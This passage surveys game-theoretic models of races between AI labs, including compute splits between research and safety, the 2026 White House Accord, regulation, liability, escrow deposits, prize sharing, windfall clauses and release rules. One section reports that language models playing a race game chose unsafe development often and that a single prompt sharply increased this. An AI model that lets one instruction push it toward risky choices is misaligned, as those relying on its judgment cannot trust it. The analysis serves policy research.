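Labs still advance with a research share of only 0.06% because compute keeps doubling. According to the formulas, labs under the common rule need almost 57 months to cover the first quarter of the distance in capability, but less than five months to cover the second half, which takes about three months in the race. Meanwhile, safety knowledge removes more than 99% of the original danger at each level of capability.

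The calculation's most doubtful assumption is that researchers would remove 8% of the remaining danger every month for almost six years, with no diminishing returns, while the AI they could study barely improved. If they can learn some things only from more capable systems, the risk after 69 months would be higher than 5.8%, and increasing AI capability more steadily might be safer.

### How much of the gap comes from the contest

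Gan removes the two forces behind the race, the contest and the hazard externality, one at a time.

If arriving early no longer improves the odds of winning, labs use only 0.33% of their compute for research, take 55 months and face a 12% risk. Ending the contest in this way closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between the race and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. Its share is smaller if labs first count all the hazard they add while still competing for the prize. In that case they use 3.1% of their compute for research and the risk is 33%, so ending the contest afterward closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, ending the contest closes 65% of the gap.

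The two forces multiply each other, because a lab that counts only a third of its hazard acts as if every reward for speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Neither force alone would bring the labs near 50%.

The contest accounts for less of the gap when the risk at full speed is lower. Gan repeats the exercise with a risk of 25%, the probability that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%. Removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if done first, 20% if done second and 44% on average, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

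If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality alone are enough to push labs above 50% research. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, though not specifically for a race at full speed. Because V is proportional to cumulative hazard, the formulas imply that if the full-speed risk is below about 4%, the labs would not want to slow down even if they all did so together.

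### One careful lab

If one of the three labs cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06% and the others respond as they please, they slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. With a less drastic cut, one lab achieves only a slightly larger share of what all three would achieve together. If one lab cuts its research to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do, so the one lab achieves 30% of the reduction.

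Under Gan's payoff formula, the careful lab's expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's payoff more than doubles because the rivals are safer and face one fewer serious competitor. Under the common rule, every lab would get more than three times what it gets in the race. But each lab would still gain by speeding up while the others followed the rule, so a voluntary pledge would fail in this model.

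In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole period and can't react to what the others do. Labs in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react, which is why pacing sometimes holds there without enforcement. Gan's figure of 27% is therefore a better guide to what a lab achieves when its rivals can't see it slow down than to what it would achieve with good monitoring.

### Publishing every finding

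Gan's model has two ways to slow the labs. One is a common rule. The other is for every lab to publish its capability findings at once, which he calls open source in its ideal form. All labs then work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so the contest disappears.

The hazard externality disappears too. With separate frontiers, a lab keeps the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but bears only a third of the added hazard. With a shared frontier, its research brings everyone's arrival forward and raises everyone's hazard, each by a third as much as if all three labs had made the same effort. Because benefit and hazard shrink in the same proportion, the lab weighs them as the whole industry would, and research falls to the same 0.06%.

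Real publication would fall short of this. A lab that publishes after a delay keeps its lead until then, and one that withholds its best work has a strong incentive to speed up again. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out, would also read the findings. What labs publish matters too, because releasing safety findings, or letting monitors check how much compute goes into safety, doesn't stop a lab from getting ahead on capability.

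### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, appoint an internal team to check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

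Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. Turning the four promises into law, which the text says may make sense later, would not change that.

The audits could still make labs put more effort into safety. If they raised every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. By the formulas, it would fall to about 46% if labs kept their research at 50%, but labs raise their research to 75% because safer conditions make speed more attractive. Audits that made safety research more productive would also lower the risk, but faster racing would cancel 26% to 34% of the improvement in the cases Gan tests.

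These are large reductions for a voluntary agreement, though nothing in the accord requires anyone to multiply safety spending by five. The size of the labs' response is also doubtful, because putting 75% into research and 25% into safety leaves nothing for serving customers. This can happen in the model only because its labs earn nothing from customers.

The conclusion about speed also follows almost directly from the model's design, in which information about rivals can't affect anyone's choices. Outside evaluators might help labs pace one another if they reported each lab's progress to its rivals, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results.

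### Whether 69 months is best for society

The common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out the effects on consumers and the losses other people would suffer in a catastrophe. Consumers would wait more than four years longer for advanced AI but could use most of the labs' compute in the meantime. The 69-month pace is therefore best for the labs, but the calculation doesn't show that it is best for society.

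The earlier definition of welfare, with its benefit B and loss D, helps show which way the answer would move. If each month of delay destroys a share d of the benefit, another month is worthwhile when V × (B + D) is at least d × B, or

V ≥ d × p*

where p* is the acceptance cutoff, B/(B + D).

If a catastrophe destroys only the benefit, the cutoff is 100% and society needs V to be at least d. A society that lost 9% of the benefit for each year of waiting, or 0.75% a month, would then choose to wait 55 months and accept a 12% risk, as labs do without a contest, and 69 months would be too slow. Bostrom's estimate that 2.5% of people die each year before they can benefit implies a loss of only about 0.2% a month, close to the labs' own discount rate.

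If D is nine times B, the cutoff is 10% and delay becomes much easier to justify. Even if waiting destroyed 9% of the benefit a year, society would accept another month of delay for a 0.075% reduction in hazard. That is less than a third of the reduction the labs require, so society would want a slower pace than the common rule sets. It would prefer a faster pace only if waiting destroyed more than about 30% of the benefit a year. On Gan's figures, 69 months is therefore more likely to be too short for society than too long, provided that safety researchers can keep learning at the assumed rate.

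A moderate slowdown can help a lot but still leave society worse off than it would be with no advanced AI. If B is 100 and D is 900, welfare is −650 in the 18-month race and −370 when the common rule can add at most 12 months. After 69 months, welfare is 42 before subtracting any benefit lost by waiting, and it stays positive if waiting loses less than about 45% of the benefit.

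## When safety rules, liability and prize sharing raise welfare

A speed limit leaves a lab's reasons for racing unchanged. Governments can also try to change those reasons by making careless work less profitable, charging labs for the danger they create, or giving the loser part of the prize.

### When safety needs enforcement

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which two labs choose between safe and unsafe development in each of many rounds. Safety costs money, and an unsafe lab moves s times as fast as a safe one. The first lab to finish wins a large prize, and labs that finish together split it. A lab that always skips safety has a probability p of suffering a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. In the basic version, a setback harms no one else, so it is much milder than a catastrophe.

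The 100 simulated labs tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most instead of calculating best responses. The simulation shows which kind of development spreads.

Suppose a safe lab needs 100 rounds to reach a prize of 10,000, and an unsafe lab is 1.5 times as fast. Two safe labs each earn half the prize, or 50 a round. Two unsafe labs finish in 67 rounds, so each earns 75 a round if it avoids a setback. An unsafe lab that races a safe one takes the whole prize, or 150 a round. The table gives expected earnings per round, excluding the small sums labs earn along the way.

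| Setback risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe lab facing a safe one | Safe lab facing an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| **60%** | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| **90%** | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

Labs do better if all of them are safe when 50 is more than 75 × (1 − p). In general, this requires

p > 1 − 1/s

which is 33% when s is 1.5. Safe development spreads on its own only if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe lab then averages 25 a round, and an unsafe one averages 112.5 × (1 − p). The condition is

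p > 1 − 1/(3s)

or 78%. Above 78%, labs become safe without any help. Between 33% and 78%, they would all earn more if all were safe, but unsafe development spreads, so enforcing safety raises their welfare. Below 33%, they earn more by taking the risk, and a regulator who enforces safety at a 20% risk lowers their earnings from 60 to 50.

That last finding is the most useful to opponents of regulation, but it rests on two generous assumptions. One is that finishing 1.5 times as fast makes the prize worth 1.5 times as much, as if the labs could start another race straight away. If there is only one race, each round lasts a month, and labs discount the future at 5% a year, finishing 33 months sooner makes the prize worth only 15% more. Risk-taking is then better for the labs only when the chance of disaster is below about 13%.

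The other assumption is that welfare means the labs' average payoff. If a setback is a catastrophe that also harms outsiders, the 33% limit has to be multiplied by society's acceptance cutoff. With a cutoff of 10%, skipping safety is better for society only when the risk is below 3.3%. If there is also only a single race, the limit falls to about 1.3%. Enforcement can still do harm in the case of a catastrophe, but only over a small range of risks.

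Han and colleagues also model races in which the labs share the setback. Sharing it changes nothing in short races, most likely because a safe lab that faces an unsafe one was going to lose the prize anyway. Adding labs matters more, because it becomes more likely that at least one skips safety and wins. Enforcement is then necessary over a wider range of risks, and the region where safety spreads on its own disappears.

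### Long races and excessive caution

If the prize is very far away, labs care more about what they earn in each round. In the paper's example, two labs share a market worth 4 a round and safety costs each of them 1, so two safe labs earn 1 each. Suppose a regulator detects unsafe work half the time, and a lab that is caught loses that round's earnings. Two unsafe labs then average 1.5 each before accounting for setbacks, so they earn more than safe labs as long as the setback risk is below 33%.

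But safe development spreads here even when the risk is zero. Against an even mix of rivals, a safe lab earns 1.4 on average and an unsafe one earns 1.35, because the safe lab takes the whole market whenever the regulator catches an unsafe rival. The labs end up worse off because they are too careful, and Han and colleagues conclude that less monitoring would raise welfare.

All the extra income in this example comes from not paying for safety, which costs half of a safe lab's revenue. If safety cost 0.2 instead of 1, two safe labs would earn 1.8 each and would always do better than two unsafe ones. The paper also finds that labs are too cautious when nobody monitors them, at risks between 25% and 50% with these figures. That finding depends on a payoff formula in which a lab that copies an unsafe rival runs no setback risk. If the copier ran the same risk as its rival, this range would disappear.

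In long races, sharing the setback leads more labs to take risks, because a careful lab can now lose its earnings through a rival's mistake and so gains less by being careful. Han and colleagues count this as an improvement, since it brings labs closer to the behaviour that maximises their average payoff. It would not be an improvement for people outside the labs if the setback reached them too.

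### Sanctions and rewards between labs

Labs can also enforce safety themselves. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model this in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. In their model, a safe lab can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share research with it, but doing so also slows the safe lab.

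If a sanction slows both the safe lab and the unsafe lab it punishes by at least the unsafe lab's original speed, neither ever finishes. Unsafe labs then win the prize only when they race each other, and safe development spreads whenever the setback risk is above 1 − 1/s, where s is the unsafe lab's speed relative to a safe lab's. In the short race, this covers all setback risks from 33% to 78%, the range where safety is better but doesn't spread on its own. Once all labs are safe, the threat slows no one, because safe labs don't sanction one another. In other cases, sanctions also suppress risk-taking that would have made the labs better off.

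Rewards avoid that problem in several of the cases Han and colleagues examine. A safe lab rewards another safe lab by giving up some speed to help it, for instance by lending staff. If a safe lab moves at a speed of 1, loses 0.1 by giving help and gains 0.5 by receiving it, two safe labs that help each other move at 1.4. That is almost as fast as unsafe labs, so taking the risk is better for them only if it is below about 7%. This assumes that help adds far more speed to the lab that receives it than it takes from the lab that gives it, which may be true of a safety method but hardly of scarce computing power. Competitors that exchange staff and refuse to deal with outsiders may also need permission from antitrust authorities.

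*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models labs that compete with and copy only some of the others. The results hardly change when every lab has the same number of connections, but unsafe development becomes less common in both short and long races when a few labs have very many connections and most have few. The paper suggests that regulators could therefore influence every lab by intervening with a well-connected minority. However, its networks have around 1,000 members, which fits the many firms that build products with AI better than the handful of frontier labs.

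### People and language models in the same race

Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the source of the earlier deadlock example, provides a rough test of one of these thresholds. In the experiment, 341 people played a two-player version of the race. It lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The player in front won 100.

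Only a winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything. The probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment, for a winner who had been unsafe in every round, and half that for one who had been unsafe in half the rounds. Two players who were always unsafe could expect 61 each in the 10% treatment, 27 in the 60% treatment and 7 in the 90% treatment, compared with 59 each for two who were always safe.

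In simulated populations that copy success, the predicted share of unsafe choices is 99% at a risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%, which fits a threshold of about 78%. The human players did not show this sharp drop, and the preregistered comparison found no clear difference between the 60% and 90% treatments. Later analysis linked unsafe choices to the opponent's previous choice, to being behind and to the player's own first choice.

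This is a reason for caution about any policy that works only by increasing the losses from failure. Players who mostly react to their rival may respond more to a rule that visibly restrains the rival than to a larger penalty for themselves. However, the links to the race's history are exploratory, and we can infer little from nine rounds of a game about how a company's board would decide.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They compared 60 game records from each of seven models with 340 complete human records, counting unsafe choices over the first five rounds.

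| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
| **People** | 56% |
| **Three Gemini models** | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but most of the difference between human and model play doesn't show up in averages. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play into eleven patterns. People used all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 record fell into one of two.

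The models may also not have understood the game. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. Its unsafe play rose from 52% to 61% when it was told the immediate consequences of each choice, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

In races with three to five players, one instruction could reverse a model's behaviour. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development in 20% of decisions when leading and 33% when last. After a prompt described its company's executive as a strong risk-taker, those figures rose to 63% and 50%. These models are therefore poor substitutes for labs in tests of regulation, and their "safe" choices in a game don't show that they are safe to use.

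### Charging the lab that goes first

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a deployment race in which a lab loses the same amount in a catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so the size of that loss doesn't deter it from going first.

In the earlier example, deployment costs 10, is safe with a probability of 80%, and costs each of two labs 100 if it goes wrong. The labs deploy once the prize passes 12.5. For the two labs together, deploying beats never deploying only when

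0.8 × prize > 10 + 0.2 × 200

so the prize has to be above 62.5. Liability can close the gap because only the lab that deploys has to pay it. If that lab must pay an extra amount F when its AI proves unsafe, it deploys first only once

0.8 × prize > 10 + 0.2 × F

The two conditions match when the payment, F, is 200, twice what one lab loses. Ordinary liability covers only the harm done to others because people, such as drivers, already have a reason to avoid being hurt themselves. In this race, a lab's own loss gives it no such reason, so F has to cover everyone's loss, including the payer's. If society loses 900 in total, F has to be 900, and a lab then deploys only if the prize exceeds 237.5.

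A threshold of 62.5 ensures only that deployment is no worse for the two labs than having no AI, not that they deploy at the best time. In the model, longer safety research makes deployment safer, so a planner might still wait after the prize passes 62.5.

Liability can also be too high. Under Choi and colleagues' condition, a firm that captures little of its technology's value may hold back a product that society would want, and a larger liability payment makes that more likely. This concern matters most for harms that society could survive and repair.

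### Whether anyone can collect after a catastrophe

A court can't award damages if nobody survives to sue, and a bankrupt lab can't pay for an economic collapse. A lab that knows this will ignore any penalty that applies only after such a disaster.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* therefore proposes that labs hand over the money beforehand, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. An independent custodian would hold it, and a lab would forfeit it by deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. According to the paper, no company or government could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but smaller sums would still help. In the example, a payment of 50 would raise the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 25.

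The deposits needn't be as large as the paper suggests. In its formula, a lab pays only if its AI turns out to be unsafe, which happens 20% of the time, but under the proposed rule an uncertified lab would lose its deposit for certain. A certain loss of 40 deters as much as a 20% chance of losing 200. A smaller deposit is easier to finance, but the rule rewards labs for getting certified, even if the tests miss the dangers that matter. A lab could then recover its deposit and deploy a dangerous system.

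The paper also argues that liability for smaller disasters can help prevent the largest ones. The same fault in an AI could cause either, and a lab can't tell in advance which. This is a good reason to penalise survivable accidents heavily. But if only a quarter of failures left both a working court and a solvent lab, the lab would pay in only 5% of cases, and F would have to be 800 instead of 200. A lab with assets of 300 would disregard any liability above that amount.

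A lab might also decide that winning is worth forfeiting its deposit. The paper acknowledges that this could happen when winning means lasting dominance, so it combines liability with sharing the prize.

Accidents alone would do little to slow the race, according to the same analysis. A small disaster might convince both labs that a large one would be worse than they had thought, but neither would wait longer as a result. That argument leaves out what labs would learn from an accident about the chance of failure. If an accident lowered their estimate of the chance of a safe deployment from 80% to 50%, the prize threshold for deploying would rise from 12.5 to 20. This would deter them somewhat, but far too little, because deployment would not be worthwhile for the two labs together until the prize reached 220.

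### Giving the loser a share

A lab hurries partly because coming second is so much worse than coming first. If the loser receives a share S of a successful prize, the first mover gains only the difference between the two shares. Deploying first is then better than following when

(1 − 2S) × 0.8 × prize > 10

With a share of 40%, the threshold rises from 12.5 to 62.5, the level at which the two labs together break even. If each lab would lose 900 in a catastrophe instead of 100, the required share is about 49%.

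Prize sharing can remove the labs' expected losses, which liability can't do. With a prize of 62.5 and a liability of 200, the lab that deploys expects to lose 20, but it goes ahead because it would lose the same amount by waiting. With a 40% share and no liability, leading and following are both worth exactly zero, so neither lab has to accept one loss to avoid another just as large.

Too large a share creates the opposite problem, excess delay. At 50%, a follower gets as much as the leader without the deployment cost of 10, so each lab waits for the other, however valuable the technology becomes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* defends some excess delay as insurance, arguing that the benefits lost by waiting are finite and recoverable. This holds for profits, but if the delay postpones a cure, the deaths in the meantime can't be reversed.

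In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes instead of giving the money to the loser. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this clause to the model from Armstrong and colleagues, in which a laggard cuts safety to overtake the leader.

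Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and v the value to a lab of the donated money, where keeping the money is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. The clause changes the labs' enmity, e, to

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ + τv)

Because the winner keeps less of the prize, losing is less bad for a lab, so labs give up less safety to win. Bova and colleagues model two labs with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 2. The table applies their formulas with v set to 0.6 and calculates social welfare from the earlier values of 100 for a success and 900 for the loss from a catastrophe.

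| Share pledged | Catastrophe risk | Each lab's expected payoff | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 23% | 0.578 | −129 |
| **Half** | 15% | 0.575 | −48 |
| **All** | 0% | 0.600 | 100 |

A half pledge reduces the danger but leaves the labs slightly worse off and society still worse off than with no AI. A full pledge is better for everybody. The labs gain from it if they value a donated dollar at 58 cents or more (v ≥ 0.58), which Bova and colleagues consider a surprisingly wide range. This is quite a demanding condition for a company, because its owners would have to like the charity better than a rival's success, which they value at only 0.5.

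The condition is easier to meet in more dangerous races, because labs then have more to gain from safety. A v of about 0.33 is enough with five labs, and about 0.29 is enough with two labs that consider a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe.

Labs that already know their positions may need a smaller pledge. In the earlier case, a leader 0.2 ahead can sustain a safety level of only 0.4. If v is 0.6, a pledge of 71% is just enough for full safety. It raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.71 and the laggard's from 0.20 to 0.57. A leader far enough ahead to be fully safe without a pledge gains nothing by joining, so the best time to sign is before anyone has a large lead.

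In this model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This protects signatories from outsiders who would benefit without donating, but it also lets a single lab or foreign government block the whole arrangement. The clause also depends on the winner keeping its promise to pay. Bova and colleagues show that labs would seldom want to cancel the clause during the race, but it is harder to know whether a lab would pay after winning, when it may be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

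The fall in risk to zero also depends on the model's assumption that any lab can make its AI completely safe by working more slowly. If some risk remains no matter how slowly labs work, sharing the prize removes only the risk caused by rushing.

### Taxes, standards and waiting periods

A government could also charge labs when they release a model, before any harm occurs. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) compares such a tax with three alternatives. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it is marked "preliminary and incomplete" on its first page.

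Two firms start developing models at the same time. Quality rises from 0 towards 1 as they work, and the harm from releasing a model is (1 − quality)². The first firm to release gets 70% of the market and the other gets 30%. Zero welfare means that neither firm releases a model. Qi reports the following results for a discount rate of 10% a year.

| Policy | Years until release | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|
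| **None** | 0.38 | −0.587 |
| **Tax equal to the harm** | 0.78 | 0.109 |
| **Commitments that firms keep** | 2.40 | 0.702 |
| **Best minimum standard** | 2.64 | 0.705 |

Without any policy, the firms release models of 32% quality, and society would be better off with no release. The tax closes 54% of the welfare gap between this outcome and the best one, which is enough to make society better off with the race than without any release. It doesn't close the rest because a firm still gains 40 percentage points of market share by going first. A higher tax would delay release further, but by Qi's formulas it would have to be roughly 110 times the harm to make firms wait until the best date.

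A minimum standard stops firms from rushing out a model before it reaches a set quality. The standard can achieve the best outcome alone, as the paper's fourth proposition shows, although the introduction says that this requires both a tax and a standard. The best standard is a quality of 93%. By the time a model reaches it, waiting longer would lower a firm's profit, so both firms release as soon as they meet the standard.

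In this example, setting the standard too low does more harm than setting it too high. A standard of 50% only brings welfare up to zero, while one of 99.5% leaves it at 0.59 despite doubling the wait. That favours a strict standard when a poor model would do a lot of harm, although a regulator who demanded perfection would prevent the technology from ever being released.

Safety is much harder to measure than Qi's "quality", which combines usefulness and safety in one number that always rises with time. The European Union's AI Act requires assessments before companies can sell high-risk systems, but Qi notes that the technical standards for these assessments have been repeatedly delayed. A vague standard may only impose a waiting period. A standard in one jurisdiction may also lead firms to release elsewhere first.

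Commitments do almost as well as the best standard because both firms would earn more by waiting 2.4 years. But if a firm can secretly break its promise, both firms break theirs and release at 0.38 years. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when safety measures lagged behind capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued.

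Qi claims that society is worse off under any rule that makes firms wait a fixed time between announcing a finished model and releasing it, with no changes to the model in the meantime. According to Qi, firms respond by announcing earlier by the full length of the wait, so they release a less developed model on the same date as they would have without the rule. A wait of 0.19 years, half the time that firms would otherwise spend on development, lowers welfare from −0.587 to −1.144.

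Three conditions must all hold: the firm can't improve the model while it waits, competition is intense, and the advantage of being first comes from the announcement rather than the release. Qi finds that the delay raises the model's quality if firms can keep improving it while they wait.

Even when all three conditions hold, the preprint asserts that firms would announce earlier but doesn't derive it. Under its profit formula, a wait reduces the profit from every possible announcement date by the same percentage, so the most profitable date doesn't change. Firms should still announce at 0.38 years and release 0.19 years later. Quality would stay the same, and welfare would rise slightly, to −0.576, because the harm would come later. The preprint gives regulators a good reason to let labs fix problems during a safety review, but it doesn't show that waiting periods backfire.

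### Choosing among the instruments

The table covers the instruments in this section and assumes that a regulator can enforce them.

| Instrument | What it changes | When it helps | When it does little or harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compulsory safety work** | The speed a lab gains by skipping safety | Everyone would gain from safety, but unsafe labs win | The risk is very low, or labs would be safe anyway |
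| **Fines for unsafe work** | Earnings from each unsafe round | Labs profit from carelessness before the race ends | Safety is expensive and the danger is small |
| **Sanctions by rivals** | An unsafe lab's speed | Safe labs can identify unsafe ones and slow them down | They suppress risks worth taking |
| **Rewards for safety** | A safe lab's speed | Help is cheap to give and valuable to receive | Helping costs the giver about as much as it benefits the other lab |
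| **Liability after harm** | The first mover's loss from a failure | Society survives and the lab can pay | Nobody can collect, or the lab captures too little of the benefit |
| **Collateral before deployment** | The cost of deploying without a certificate | Certificates track real safety | Tests miss the main danger, or winning is worth more than the deposit |
| **A share for the loser** | The gap between first and second place | Fear of losing drives early deployment | The share is so large that each lab waits for the other |
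| **Windfall clause** | How much a lab dislikes losing | All labs sign early and value the donations | One lab refuses, or the winner breaks its promise |
| **Release tax** | The profit from releasing a poor model | The government can estimate harm in advance | Most of the rush comes from the advantage of being first |
| **Minimum standard** | The earliest date a lab can release | Regulators can measure safety | The standard is vague, far too strict or easy to avoid abroad |
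| **Waiting period** | The time between completion and release | Labs can keep improving the model | Labs respond by submitting unfinished models that they can't change |
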